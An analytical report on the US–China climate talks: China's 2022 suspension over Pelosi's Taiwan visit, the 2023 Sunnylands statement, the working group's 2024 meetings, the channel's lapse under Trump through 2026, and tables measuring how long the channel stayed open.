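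The first effect of the suspension was to cancel the working group that the two governments had promised at Glasgow. Climate Home News' *US-China climate working group cancelled after Pelosi's Taiwan visit* reported that the group's first official meeting had been due in September, after months of preparation. Officials and experts were to discuss methane, clean electricity, the reuse of materials, climate action by cities and probably forests. Methane, electricity and forests were thought to be American priorities, while China had pushed for cities. Kerry and Xie were to oversee the group, with technical specialists running its separate strands. The group had not met in the nine months since Glasgow, and Woodroofe told Climate Home News that people had begun to wonder why. Ma Jun, who directs an environmental institute in Beijing, said in South China Morning Post's *Suspension of China-US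 climate talks clouds prospects for joint research, academics say* that the envoys' contact "was about to enter a more substantive phase".

Kerry called the decision "disappointing and misguided" and said that it did not punish the United States but "punishes the world, particularly the developing world". Lincoln Daily News' *U.S.-China diplomatic breakdown clouds outlook for global climate progress*, a Reuters report, also quotes him arguing that no country should hold back progress on a problem like climate change "because of bilateral differences". He was arguing for keeping climate cooperation separate from other disputes, which China had just refused to do by suspending the talks.

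Beijing based its justification on what it calls the one-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Wang Wenbin, another foreign ministry spokesman, said on 10 August that this principle was the political foundation of US–China relations. Xinhua's *US must bear consequences of climate talks suspension* (2022) quotes him calling the countermeasures "justified and a reasonable response" to a provocation. He argued in CGTN's *China's suspension of climate change talks with U.S. is a legitimate countermeasure* (2022) that Pelosi had undermined this foundation, so the United States was responsible for the resulting breakdown in cooperation.

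The ministry chose to suspend the talks. It picked eight items out of a much larger relationship and itself called them countermeasures, though the image of a foundation makes the suspension sound like a collapse that nobody in Beijing chose. Wang's argument may explain why China thought it was entitled to retaliate, but it does not explain why China included climate.

### A trip the president did not control

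The Biden administration had agreed the Glasgow declaration, but China suspended climate talks over a congressional leader's visit to Taiwan. On 1 August, when House Speaker Nancy Pelosi had still not confirmed the trip, reporters questioned John Kirby, a spokesman for the National Security Council, about it (White House, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2022). Kirby said that Congress was an independent branch of government, that the Speaker made her own decisions and that Biden had told Xi so by telephone the week before. Security officials had briefed Pelosi and her staff before she set out, but Biden had not spoken to her directly about the trip.

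The reporters were not satisfied. Pelosi belonged to Biden's party, and he had said publicly that the military did not think the visit was a good idea. One reporter asked whether Biden would stay silent if a senior lawmaker planned a trip to North Korea or Moscow. Kirby answered that the president would be consistent. He also cited Newt Gingrich's 1997 visit to Taiwan as Speaker as a precedent, and insisted that American policy had not changed. He said the United States did not support Taiwan's independence and opposed any unilateral change by either side. At the next day's White House briefing, after Pelosi had landed, he said the trip had been "the Speaker's decision".

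The Chinese government did not accept this defence. Hua wrote on 5 August that if the United States were a responsible country it "should have prevented" Pelosi's "irresponsible aggression early on" (reproduced in Daily Caller News Foundation 2022). Her view has some merit. Kirby had told reporters that Speakers commonly fly on American military aircraft and that the administration would see to Pelosi's safety, so the trip used the executive's resources even if it did not need the executive's permission. Biden could have publicly asked her not to go, but he could not have ordered her to stay. A threat is much weaker when the government it targets can only plead with the person concerned and cannot comply itself.

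Hours before the countermeasures, China had announced sanctions on Pelosi and her family. This was close to the punishment McGillivray and Smith recommend, because it fell on the person responsible and would not outlast her. Suspending the climate talks instead punished an administration that said it had not chosen the trip. This was not irrational if China wanted future presidents to restrain future Speakers. But it meant that the two presidents' endorsement of the climate channel could not protect it from politicians who had no part in it. Pelosi did not oppose climate cooperation; as Speaker, she had assured COP25 in 2019 that the United States was "still in".

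### The argument for insulation

Kerry and others had reasons for expecting climate cooperation to survive such a quarrel. Set out as an argument, they come to this:

1. Both governments need the cooperation.
2. Both accept that it can be separated from their other disputes.
3. Both lose equally when it stops.
4. Outsiders blame whichever government stops it.
5. Therefore neither government will stop it because of another dispute.

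The conclusion does not quite follow, even if every premise is true. A government may need cooperation, lose by stopping it, take the blame and still decide that some other aim is worth the price. Suppose that a government gains g from stopping, in the signal it sends abroad and the approval it wins at home. It loses l in cooperation and b in blame. It will stop when

g > l + b.

Insulation holds only if l + b exceeds g for both governments in every dispute. The premises are reasons to think l and b are large, but none of them concerns g. Few disputes could raise g more for China than one over Taiwan could.

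### Greenhouse, oasis and desert

The claim that both sides accepted separation is the easiest to check, because both stated their positions in public. Kerry stated the American position on 27 January 2021, a week after Biden took office, in a briefing published by the White House (2021). He called climate "a critical standalone issue" and said it was urgent to "find a way to compartmentalize". He said disputes over intellectual property, market access and the South China Sea would "never be traded" for anything related to climate. The United States could decide on its own not to make concessions elsewhere in exchange for climate cooperation, but it needed China's agreement to keep cooperating on climate despite disputes on other issues.

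China refused that agreement within a day. Zhao said cooperation in particular areas was closely linked with relations as a whole, unlike "flowers that can bloom in a greenhouse despite winter chill". E3G's *Surprisingly, climate is presenting an early test of Biden's China doctrine* adds that Yang Jiechi, a senior Chinese diplomat, warned the United States not to interfere in Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang if it wanted to avoid damaging trust and cooperation.

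The best-known exchange followed in September, when Kerry was in Tianjin for climate negotiations and spoke by video to the foreign minister, Wang Yi. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's official account, *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021), Wang said the Americans wanted climate to be an "oasis" in the relationship, but that if deserts surrounded it, "sooner or later, the 'oasis' will be desertified". He said climate cooperation could not be "divorced from the overall situation". News reports, including one by DW, reported him as saying this could happen "very soon", a sharper warning than the official English version. Wang also told the United States to respond to China's existing demands, and Yang told Kerry that Washington should "correct wrongdoings".

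Kerry replied that climate was "not ideological, not partisan, and not a geostrategic weapon" (Stanway, 2021, *U.S. climate envoy Kerry urges China to keep politics out*). The Chinese account has him taking a softer line, saying that climate cooperation might also create opportunities to deal with difficulties in the wider relationship. If that is accurate, Kerry was also suggesting a link, but the one he preferred, in which climate cooperation would help the wider relationship.

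The premise therefore misdescribes China's stated policy, but China's conduct was more accommodating than its statements. Two months after the remark about the oasis, Xie and Kerry produced the Glasgow declaration, though Washington had not met Wang's demands. US sanctions imposed on Chinese solar companies in 2021 over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang had not ended the talks either. Li Shuo of Greenpeace East Asia told E&E News that the two countries had long been willing to keep a separate "cooperative" lane, with climate as its most prominent issue. John Podesta, who had advised Obama on climate, recalled some less formal pauses in earlier years.

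Woodroofe saw the suspension as a shift in Beijing's approach, away from treating climate as an oasis. China's conduct changed, but the change was largely consistent with its earlier warnings. The record of 2021 and 2022 fits a government that tolerated considerable friction over trade and human rights, reserved the right to stop cooperating, and used that right over Taiwan. We cannot tell from one suspension where the limit lies. The trigger may have been the subject of Taiwan, the rank of the visitor or the accumulation of earlier grievances. Months before the visit, Kerry said in South China Morning Post's *US climate chief says fraught relations with China spell 'serious trouble'* that cooperation had become harder and that if climate turned into a weapon in the bilateral dispute, "we're cooked".

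### How much either side needed the talks

Kerry said that the countries needed each other because, given their share of world emissions, neither could limit warming alone. Wang Yi agreed that cooperation served both sides. This shows that each country needs the other's emissions to fall, but not that either needs bilateral talks for this to happen. Only a need for the talks themselves would discourage a government from stopping them.

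Analysts disagreed about how much the talks had achieved. Li Shuo credited earlier exchanges with helping to bring about the Paris Agreement, and with playing some part in China's decisions to aim for carbon neutrality and to stop building coal plants abroad. Bernice Lee of Chatham House, a British think tank, wrote in China Dialogue's collection that the Glasgow declaration had improved the mood at COP26 but brought no new targets from either country. Belinda Schäpe of E3G, a climate think tank, thought the bilateral channels had produced little since then. Her colleague Alexandra Hackbarth told Climate Home News that both governments were acting on climate outside the talks and would continue to.

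Xie had held 31 video meetings and four in-person meetings with Kerry's team in a single year, by his own count, which Liu Yuanling of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences cited. But Teng Fei of Tsinghua University told the South China Morning Post that the more important cooperation, on technology, had ended in 2020, when the joint clean energy research centre closed because the Trump administration was not interested in continuing it.

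By August 2022 the channel consisted largely of meetings, held or planned. Xie said that the two joint statements of 2021 were about to enter their implementation phase. The working group had never met and had almost nobody to defend it, whereas a programme already cutting methane leaks in both countries would have had a budget, as well as engineers and provincial officials who would lose from a suspension. If this is right, such a channel is easiest to stop in its first years, before it has delivered much of what it promised.

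### Who lost more

A supporter of keeping climate talks separate from other disputes could point out that both countries suffer from a warmer climate, so both lose when they stop working together, but they don't lose equally. Warming harms everyone over decades, while cancelling a meeting hurts the people who wanted it, who in 2022 seem to have been mostly American. If Climate Home News' sources were right about the agenda, three of the subjects were American priorities and one was Chinese.

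According to Brookings' *The risk of John Kerry following his own China policy*, people familiar with Kerry's thinking said he regarded climate as by far the most important issue between the two countries. Some of Biden's other advisers worried about how Kerry's role would fit into a wider China strategy. Inside Climate News' *Climate Envoy John Kerry Seeks Restart to US Emissions Talks With China* reported at the end of August that Kerry had publicly urged Xi to restart the talks after the suspension. He hoped the two countries could "get back together" before COP27 in November. Xie said in the same month that the United States was fully responsible for the situation.

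Joanna Lewis, a professor at Georgetown University, thought that China had been looking for measures that "would actually sting" the United States. If she is right, Beijing suspended climate talks because it expected the Americans to mind. China may have valued the talks just as much, since governments sometimes give up something they value to show how serious they are. Still, China kept its own loss small. Xie said at COP27 that unofficial exchanges had never stopped (S&P Global, 2022). *Biden and Xi unshackle Cop27 climate teams to formalise talks* (Lo, 2022) reported that formal cooperation was set to resume after the two leaders met in Bali that November.

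Equal losses from a suspension would not have guaranteed that the talks were protected from other disputes, since either government could still stop if both stood to lose very little. Unequal losses are worse, because they give the side that loses less a reason to make threats. An American envoy who describes the talks as indispensable, however sincerely, makes them a more valuable target.

### Whom outsiders blamed

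When Kerry said that China had punished the developing world, he was inviting other governments to blame Beijing. Xie replied in an interview with China Daily, reported in *US responsible for climate talks halt, envoy says* (Hou, 2022), that it was the United States that had punished the world. He cited its rejection of the Kyoto Protocol, its exit from the Paris Agreement, its past emissions and the missed $100 billion goal. China's embassy in the United Kingdom said more curtly, "The US cannot represent the whole world", and added that China would continue to take part in multilateral climate work.

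This reply partly changed the subject, since the American exit from the Paris Agreement does not make it any more reasonable to cancel a meeting on methane because of Taiwan. But it was a good answer to an appeal for blame. The United States had itself abandoned climate cooperation, more completely than China was doing now, so its envoy was badly placed to call this unforgivable. Changes of government in Washington had thus weakened the threat of blame, one of the few penalties that might have deterred Beijing.

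Outside opinion was divided. Paul Bledsoe, a climate aide in the Clinton White House, told E&E News that "the onus is now on China" to show that it had a plan for cutting emissions. Woodroofe predicted more pressure and scrutiny, particularly on China. Liu blamed Pelosi for disregarding what Liu called China's bottom line. Li Shuo blamed neither government and asked for the talks to resume before COP27. Lee worried that other governments, or domestic interests in the two countries, would use the quarrel as an excuse for delay. All five were analysts or former officials, and none spoke for the developing countries that Kerry had said were harmed. Deccan Herald's *China can lower tensions over Taiwan by ending drills* (2022) reported that the United States and other Western allies had roundly condemned China's military exercises around Taiwan, but that condemnation was of the exercises, not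 the suspension of climate talks.

Blame is also hard to assign when one side stops cooperating in response to a provocation by the other. The premise holds only if outsiders can see who ended the cooperation. Everyone could see that China had announced the suspension, but those who accepted its account of Taiwan held Pelosi responsible, along with the US government for letting her visit. In almost any dispute between the two countries, the side that stopped cooperating could probably offer a similar account.

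### Competition instead of talks

Some American critics had expected China to behave this way and thought the United States should stop asking for its cooperation. Andrew Erickson, who teaches strategy at the US Naval War College, and Gabriel Collins, who studies energy at Rice University, made this case in *Competition with China Can Save the Planet* (2021), more than a year before the suspension.

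Erickson and Collins argue that China is so large that no global effort on emissions can succeed without it, and that its leaders use this to advance their interests elsewhere. Countries that ask for Chinese cooperation therefore become "supplicants" who must make concessions first. Erickson and Collins expect Beijing to respond with promises that it breaks, cannot keep, or would have met anyway because its economy had slowed. They already saw signs of this in Europe. Frans Timmermans, who led the European Union's climate policy, had reportedly avoided both human rights and the planned EU carbon border tax in a call with a Chinese vice premier in February 2021. They thought China would probably go on to demand more, such as silence about its conduct in the South China Sea. In *China's Climate Cooperation Smokescreen*, the longer version of their argument, Collins and Erickson warn of "entrapment"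 in negotiations that compromise American interests at the outset.

They proposed that the United States form a coalition, mostly of industrialised countries, and tax goods according to the emissions from making them. By their figures, coal supplied about 65% of China's electricity and 24% of America's, so the tax would fall heavily on Chinese exporters until their power became cleaner. They expected the tax to strengthen reformers inside China and win support from both American parties. Support from both parties would make another American withdrawal less likely after a change of president.

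The events of August 2022 support part of this. Erickson and Collins had said flatly that China would not keep climate separate from other disputes, and they were right at a time when Kerry still hoped it would. In *Can America Trust China to Fight Climate Change?*, their exchange with Geall, Peters and colleagues (2021), they had also quoted Wang Yi's warning that the United States could not keep challenging China over Taiwan, Xinjiang and Hong Kong and expect its help.

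Their prediction about concessions was less accurate. If the talks had given China real leverage over Washington, the Biden administration would probably have tried harder to dissuade Pelosi from visiting Taiwan. Instead, it publicly defended her right to go. It also imposed the solar sanctions while Kerry was negotiating. Leverage may work less visibly, by leading officials to withhold criticism, and the Timmermans call would be an example if the report of it is correct. But in the most visible test, China won no concession before the visit and suspended the talks afterwards to punish the United States.

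Geall and colleagues ended their side of the exchange by saying that the United States "won't get there by picking a fight with China". Responsible Statecraft's *Biden, climate change, and China* (2021) had likewise argued that Biden's plan to build a coalition against China conflicted with his climate goals. These critics accept linkage as a fact and conclude that Washington should soften its policy elsewhere, which is the concession that Erickson and Collins feared.

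Bland's *Decentering the U.S.-China Relationship in the Climate Agenda* quotes a remark by Xi that is more awkward for advocates of pressure. He said in 2023 that the pace and intensity of China's climate action "will never be influenced by others". Having said this publicly, he would find it harder to be seen giving way to a foreign tax. Taken literally, though, the remark counts equally against negotiation, because envoys also try to influence the pace. It is probably better read as an expression of pride than as a forecast of what China would do if its steel stopped selling.

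Competition can also be much milder than a punitive tax. Schäpe hoped that the two countries would try to outdo each other in clean technology at home and in financial help for poorer countries. Soon after the suspension, Colgan and Miller (2022) argued in *The rewards of rivalry* that the rivalry could serve climate goals. Two years earlier, Colgan (2020) had written in *The Climate Case Against Decoupling* that severing the links between the two economies would make it impossible to save the environment. The two positions are compatible, since countries can compete for customers and allies without cutting their ties.

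The Inflation Reduction Act, with $369 billion for climate and energy, was moving through Congress the same month China suspended the talks. The act shows that the United States could take a large step without the talks, but not that competition was the cause. It also relied on domestic spending, whereas Erickson and Collins wanted a border tax. Their proposal was not tried in 2022, so neither the suspension nor the act is evidence of whether it would have cut Chinese emissions.

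A border tax is also compatible with negotiation. Erickson and Collins wrote that a united coalition might bring China to the table for "productive negotiations", so they disagreed with Kerry partly about whether the coalition or the talks should come first. One advantage of the tax over talks is that China cannot suspend it. But it would have to survive American elections, and it would need a coalition of allies who had already seen one American government abandon its predecessor's climate policy.

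## Resumption: the road to the Sunnylands statement, and how long it lasted

The United States could have imposed a border tax without China's consent, but it needed that consent to restart the climate talks. The two governments issued their next joint statement 466 days after the suspension, at Sunnylands in California on 14 November 2023.

China had stopped the climate talks because of Taiwan, so Xi and Biden, not their climate officials, had to decide whether to resume them. Most of the officials had wanted to continue. The talks also needed negotiators, who work faster when they know each other and have stayed in touch, and a subject on which both governments could make concessions. Without such a subject, a first meeting might not have led to a second. In August 2022 only the leaders' decision was missing. Kerry and Xie were still in their posts, and they could work on the Glasgow declaration,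 most of which had not been carried out.

### From Bali to Sunnylands

Biden and Xi agreed fairly quickly to resume formal climate talks, clearing their teams to do so when they met in Bali on 14 November 2022, 101 days after the suspension. Unofficial exchanges had continued in the meantime, so the teams did not have to get to know each other again, but the Sunnylands statement still took another 365 days.

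A second quarrel accounts for part of the delay. In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory. Washington said it was spying, and Beijing said it was a civilian craft blown off course. Li Shuo, in *Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement*, written for the Asia Society, says the balloon and the 2022 suspension both disrupted climate dialogue. Neither government seems to have announced that the balloon had stopped climate talks, but the first of the two rounds that produced the statement did not begin until July. The permission given in Bali was evidently not enough to restart the talks while the rest of the relationship was getting worse.

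Kerry met Xie in Beijing from 16 to 19 July 2023. In October Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, made a climate-focused trip to China. That autumn China also published its methane control plan, about a year after the date it had given at Glasgow. The envoys met again from 4 to 7 November at Sunnylands, the estate where Obama and Xi had held talks in June 2013. A photograph published with Kerry and Xie (2023), *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis*, shows the two men on the bench the presidents had used.

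The governments released the statement one day before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco, where both leaders "welcomed" the envoys' work. Li Shuo places the statement within a wider effort to steady relations before that summit. In 2021 Wang Yi had warned that climate cooperation could not last as an oasis in a desert of poor relations. The events of 2023 fit the same idea, since climate was one of the easier things for the two governments to offer each other once they wanted better relations. The linkage that stopped the talks probably also helped restart them, which counts against the view that a channel can be protected only by insulating it from other disputes.

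The length of the interruption depends on what counts as its end. The leaders allowed formal talks 101 days after the suspension. The Beijing round began after 345 days, the joint statement came after 466, and the working group promised at Glasgow first met after 525. The 466-day figure is a fair measure of the time to the next joint commitment, but it overstates the time without contact.

### What was new in the statement

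Much of the Sunnylands statement repeats or resumes earlier work. Its first paragraph reaffirms the Shanghai and Glasgow statements of 2021, and S&P Global's *US, China to collaborate on large-scale CCUS projects* (2023) notes that the suspension had significantly delayed the work planned under both. The table separates what the two governments had already agreed or promised from what Kerry and Xie added.

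| Subject | Already in place | Added at Sunnylands |
|---|---|---|
| Working group | Promised at Glasgow, but it had never met | A decision to start it, with the two envoys in charge |
| Targets for 2035 | Both countries to file them in 2025 | Targets to cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases |
| Methane | National plans | Technical cooperation to begin at once, and methane "actions/targets" within the 2035 targets |
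| Carbon capture | A joint storage project in China, agreed in 2014 | At least five large projects in each country by 2030 |
| Renewable energy | G20 support for efforts to triple world capacity by 2030 | Each country to speed up its own construction |
| HFCs | Reductions under the Kigali Amendment | Ambitious efficiency standards for all cooling equipment they make |
| Coal | China to phase down consumption in 2026–2030 | Renewables to replace coal, oil and gas power faster, with no figure |

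The commitment that 2035 targets would cover all greenhouse gases was probably the most important addition. According to *The new U.S.-China climate statement*, by Hultman, Cui and colleagues, China had not yet included gases other than carbon dioxide in its national targets. A country can meet a carbon dioxide target while its coal mines leak more methane. A target for all greenhouse gases counts that methane too, and Li Shuo adds that it makes progress easier to track and puts China's type of target on a par with those of developed countries. But Kerry and Xie did not agree on how large the cuts would be. The statement says the cuts should be in line with the Paris temperature goal, but the same paragraph reaffirms that each country sets its own target, so each would also judge whether its cuts met that goal.

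The English and Chinese texts differ on when emissions from power generation will fall. In the English text, the two countries "anticipate" that these emissions will fall in absolute terms after peaking, and the sentence ends with "in this critical decade of the 2020s". Li Shuo read this as the first time China had openly contemplated such a fall before 2030. The Chinese text, in Tsinghua University's *关于加强合作应对气候危机的阳光之乡声明* (2023), puts the phrase about the decade at the start of the paragraph, next to the support for the G20 goal. The fall in emissions comes at the end, dated only by "after peaking". A Chinese official could therefore argue that a decline after 2030 would be consistent with the text. Even in the English text, "anticipate" expresses a forecast and does not commit either country to a fall.

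The language on renewables is similarly loose. Both countries supported the aim of tripling the world's renewable capacity, but neither committed to tripling its own. They intended to "sufficiently accelerate" construction from 2020 levels, but did not define "sufficiently".

Kerry and Xie set each country a numerical target only for carbon capture, which means trapping carbon dioxide at a power station or factory and then using or burying it. The two countries "aim to advance" at least five large projects each by 2030. The statement does not define "large", and a project can advance without operating, so a government could claim success with five sites still under construction.

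Coal is the most serious gap. Asia Society's *Understanding the U.S.-China Climate Declaration*, written after Glasgow, attributes more than 20% of the world's carbon emissions to China's use of coal. By Hultman and colleagues' count, China had over 130 gigawatts of new coal capacity under construction when the Sunnylands statement appeared. Kerry and Xie set no limit on new plants. They mentioned coal only as a fuel for renewables to displace and in a list of energy subjects on which COP28 should "send signals". The general reaffirmation in the statement's first paragraph preserved China's Glasgow promise to phase down its coal consumption, but the envoys did not repeat the promise, set a more exact date for it or put a figure on it. Neither country changed its 2030 target.

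Observers disagreed about how much the statement achieved. Hultman and colleagues, whose centre at the University of Maryland supports US–China climate collaboration, found "substantial new areas of commitment". Li Shuo found no groundbreaking domestic commitment from either side, unlike in the joint statements of the Obama years, and blamed each government's limited political room at home. Li's judgement seems closer to the text. Most of the new content concerned what future targets would cover and which officials would meet to discuss them. This made the statement easier to agree on after a long break, but it also meant that little would be lost immediately if the meetings stopped.

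The statement also does not provide for another dispute. Kerry and Xie did not say that the working group would keep meeting during a quarrel over Taiwan, or what either side should do before suspending it. They put the group under "the two special envoys on climate change", so a government could stop it by leaving its envoy post empty.

### Kerry and Xie, and the men who replaced them

The friendship between the two envoys is one possible explanation for the restart. Both had worked on US–China climate diplomacy since the Obama years. Li Shuo thought that the envoys delivering the statement themselves showed how much they did to align the two countries' interests.

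But Kerry and Xie knew each other just as well in August 2022, when they could not prevent the suspension, and in the following months, when they could not hold formal talks until their presidents had met. Their relationship therefore cannot explain why the channel closed and then reopened. It may explain how they agreed on 25 paragraphs in two four-day rounds, and it kept them in informal contact when strangers might have stopped talking. On this evidence, personal ties made the restart quicker and fuller once the leaders had allowed it, but did not cause it.

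The working group continued after both Kerry and Xie left their posts, so it did not depend on their friendship. They chaired its first session by video on 12 January 2024, according to Argus Media's *China, US launch climate action working group*. That was 59 days after the Sunnylands statement and more than two years after Glasgow. By the next meeting, in May, John Podesta, a White House adviser who had also worked for Obama, had replaced Kerry, and Liu Zhenmin, a former senior UN official, had replaced Xie.

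But this was an easy test, because Biden and Xi were both still in power and Podesta and Liu inherited an agenda that others had negotiated. Xinhua's *China, U.S. launch climate action working group* (2024) describes the group as carrying out the consensus that the two presidents had reached near San Francisco, though Kerry and Xie had designed the group in 2021. Chinese officials could therefore treat the work as an instruction from Xi. The new envoys did not produce a joint statement as broad as Sunnylands. They may have lacked the relationship that Kerry and Xie had, or they may have had no reason to negotiate a new text a few months after the last one and in an American election year.

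### What the working group did in 2024

Podesta received Liu in Washington on 8 and 9 May. Tsinghua University's *Readout on Meeting of the U.S.-China Working Group on Enhancing Climate Action* records discussions on energy, methane, the reuse of materials, forests, and low-carbon cities and provinces. The two sides promised to help train people to measure and reduce methane emissions. They also planned to follow the COP28 summit on methane and other gases with another at COP29 that November.

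This readout mentioned coal again, but in weaker words. China's Glasgow promise on coal for 2026–2030 had used the word "will", while the readout referred to "the Chinese intent", alongside the American "intent" to have entirely clean electricity by 2035. Both sides intended to exchange more technical and policy information about reaching these goals.

By the September meeting, held in Beijing from the 4th to the 6th, the group had four sub-groups, on the energy transition, methane, the reuse of materials, and states, provinces and cities, according to the American readout distributed by Public (2024). Deforestation, the fifth subject named at Sunnylands, had no sub-group, though the two sides said they would keep working to enforce their bans on illegal imports. On the last day, Podesta and Liu attended a forum on the reuse of materials and a round table on local climate action, where both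 countries' ambassadors joined them.

China Policy's *PRC holds climate meeting with US at both national and sub-national level* suggests that the round table could also be seen as a safeguard against a change of policy under Trump, who was then running for president. Local officials were already due to meet in Berkeley, California, at the end of May, which would fulfil the Sunnylands promise of a high-level event in the first half of 2024. If so, the two governments were preparing for a change of administration that the working group had no means of surviving.

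In its first year, the group delivered mainly meetings and technical exchange. Neither readout gives a figure for emissions prevented by the joint work, and neither mentions carbon capture, for which each country had accepted a numerical target. The group could have listed proposed sites by then, though it would be unfair to expect ten large industrial projects within a year.

The promise on 2035 targets fared better than the joint projects, which depended on continued talks. Each country could keep this promise alone. The Biden administration filed a target covering all greenhouse gases in December 2024, and Xi announced one for China in September 2025, long after the United States had stopped taking part in the talks. China may have been moving towards such a target anyway.

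Biden left office on 20 January 2025, 433 days after the statement. The interruption had lasted 33 days longer than the cooperation that followed it under his administration. The working group had only 374 days between its first session and Trump's inauguration.

The 433 days depend on the electoral calendar and are weak evidence of how sturdy the statement was. If Kerry and Xie had been able to issue it on the day of the Bali meeting, they and their successors would have had 798 days to carry it out. The 466 days lost between the suspension and the statement were nearly a third of Biden's term. Suspending a channel does more damage when only one of the two American parties wants the channel, because time lost under that party's president can't be made up under the other's.

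### After January 2025

Podesta left office with Biden, and Trump did not appoint a climate envoy to succeed him. Neither government seems to have announced the end of the working group. By this report's definitions the group lapsed, much as the 2013 group did, which left China with no declared decision to protest and no conditions to negotiate over.

Trump and Xi met often, so a lack of high-level contact cannot explain the lapse in climate cooperation. After their meeting in autumn 2025, Trump said China would begin buying American energy and a large sale of Alaskan oil and gas might follow. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese purchases of soybeans and the removal of measures against American companies. In May 2026 Trump went to Beijing, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's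 official account of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Iran, North Korea, rare earths, aircraft and beef, but does not mention climate.

Xi paid a return visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. China's list of results, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes tariffs, narcotics, an AI dialogue and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta, but not climate. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 1 October 2026* (2026) says that the summit "skirted climate and inked a deal for coal". The presidents met a third time on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which draws on Xinhua's account, mentions trade, Taiwan, online fraud and AI safety,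 but again not climate.

Climate talks resumed in 2023 when relations improved, but these meetings show that better relations are not always enough. Relations in 2026 were warmer than at any time during Biden's presidency, judging by how often the leaders met and what they said about each other, yet the climate channel stayed shut. Xi had closed it in 2022 over a dispute outside climate, so settling issues outside climate could help reopen it. Trump had no interest in climate itself, so China had no dispute it could settle to restart the talks.

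The White House said after the September summit that China had agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal a year in 2027 and 2028, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* and NDTV Profit's *Trump-Xi Summit Yields Coal-Buying Pledge As Tariff Talks Extend*. China has not confirmed the deal. Its own list of eight results from the summit neither mentions coal nor contradicts the American announcement. The list does endorse the outcomes of the two countries' trade consultations, which may include the purchase, but Chinese officials did not respond to reporters who telephoned to ask.

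The pledged amount is small next to the more than 4 billion tonnes of coal China burns each year, and American coal may simply replace coal from another supplier, so the effect on emissions is probably slight. The pledge would restore most of an earlier trade. According to Enerdata's *China agrees to import at least 10 Mt of US coal* (2026), China imported more than 12 million tonnes of American coal in 2024, before a tariff dispute all but ended the imports in early 2025. The purchase does not break China's promise to phase down its coal consumption, though both years fall within the five-year plan to which that promise applies. It was the only agreement on coal reported between the two governments in September 2026, whereas in May 2024 they had planned to exchange advice on using less coal.

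In Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, agreed to increase the production and supply of refined petroleum products, in a joint declaration that gave no amounts or dates, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026* (2026). Trump also welcomed cooperation on energy in a separate meeting with Xi, according to Beijing's account, relayed in Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan*, but the account doesn't specify what kind. Xi called for a "green and low-carbon transition" at the same summit, but he was addressing all the APEC economies, and no American envoy was responsible for following up.

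## How often and how long: the climate channel measured against other US–China channels

Between April 2013 and December 2026, the climate channel was open for about 87 months, or 53% of the time, and closed for about 76. These figures depend on how one defines "open", but under every definition tried below, most of the closed months followed a change of American president.

### The count

The channel counts as open on any day when both governments allow their officials to negotiate on climate or carry out joint work. It opens with a formal meeting of envoys, a joint statement or a decision by the two presidents, and closes with a declared suspension or the inauguration of a president who does not continue the work. Informal conversations do not count, nor do UN sessions at which the two countries are among nearly 200. The count ends on 1 December 2026 and uses an average month of 30.4 days.

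| From | To | Channel | Days | Months | What ended the period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 April 2013 | 20 January 2017 | Open | 1,378 | 45.3 | Trump's first inauguration |
| 20 January 2017 | 15 April 2021 | Closed | 1,546 | 50.8 | Kerry and Xie meet in Shanghai |
| 15 April 2021 | 5 August 2022 | Open | 477 | 15.7 | China suspends the talks |
| 5 August 2022 | 14 November 2022 | Closed | 101 | 3.3 | Biden and Xi meet in Bali |
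| 14 November 2022 | 20 January 2025 | Open | 798 | 26.2 | Trump's second inauguration |
| 20 January 2025 | 1 December 2026 | Closed | 680 | 22.3 | Still closed |

The count starts on 13 April 2013, which the U.S.-China Climate Change Working Group (2014) gave as the day of its founding. It could also start earlier, because the Xinhua text of the founding statement refers to several years of earlier discussions, and a ten-year framework for cooperation on energy and the environment had begun in 2008. Starting in mid-2008 would add almost five years in which the channel was open and raise the open share to about 65%.

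No announcement marked the climate channel's closure in January 2017. Xu and Stanway (2021) reported in Reuters on a "four-year hiatus" in climate diplomacy under Trump, which roughly fits the inauguration date, though some joint work continued afterward.

The reopening in 2021 could be dated seven weeks earlier. Caixin Global's *Xie Zhenhua Is Back as China's Top Climate Envoy* (2021) reports that the State Department confirmed on 26 February that Kerry had begun conversations with Xie. Global Times' *Climate veteran Xie Zhenhua, known for his toughness and eloquence* (2021) reports that China's foreign ministry also spoke of "dialogue and consultation" between them. Counting from 26 February would raise the open share only to 54%.

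The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022) records that the leaders agreed to "empower key senior officials to maintain communication" on climate, debt relief, health and food security, but it does not mention China's 2022 suspension of climate talks or its end. Two days later, CNN (2022) asked Kerry whether formal talks had resumed, and he answered, "Yes, we are talking."

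The last period has not yet ended. Carbon Brief's briefing of 26 November 2026 covered both COP31 and the Shenzhen meetings and reported no revival of bilateral climate talks. China's climate envoy, Liu Zhenmin, has had no contact with the second Trump administration and expects dialogue to resume under the next one, according to a second-hand summary of his remarks in AllMind's *China Climate Chief*.

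### Which conclusions survive a different rule

Dating the reopening to the Bali meeting in 2022 is generous, because the next joint statement, the Sunnylands statement, came a year later, on 14 November 2023. One could instead count the channel as closed until then. Under a stricter rule, it would count as open only while a joint working group existed and was meeting, from 2013 to January 2017 and again from 12 January 2024 to January 2025.

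| | Reopens at Bali | Reopens at Sunnylands | Working group only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months open | 87.2 | 75.2 | 57.6 |
| Months closed | 76.5 | 88.4 | 106.1 |
| Share of time open | 53% | 46% | 35% |
| Months closed after a change of president | 73.1 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| The same, as a share of closed time | 96% | 83% | 69% |
| Other closed months | 3.3 | 15.3 | 32.9 |

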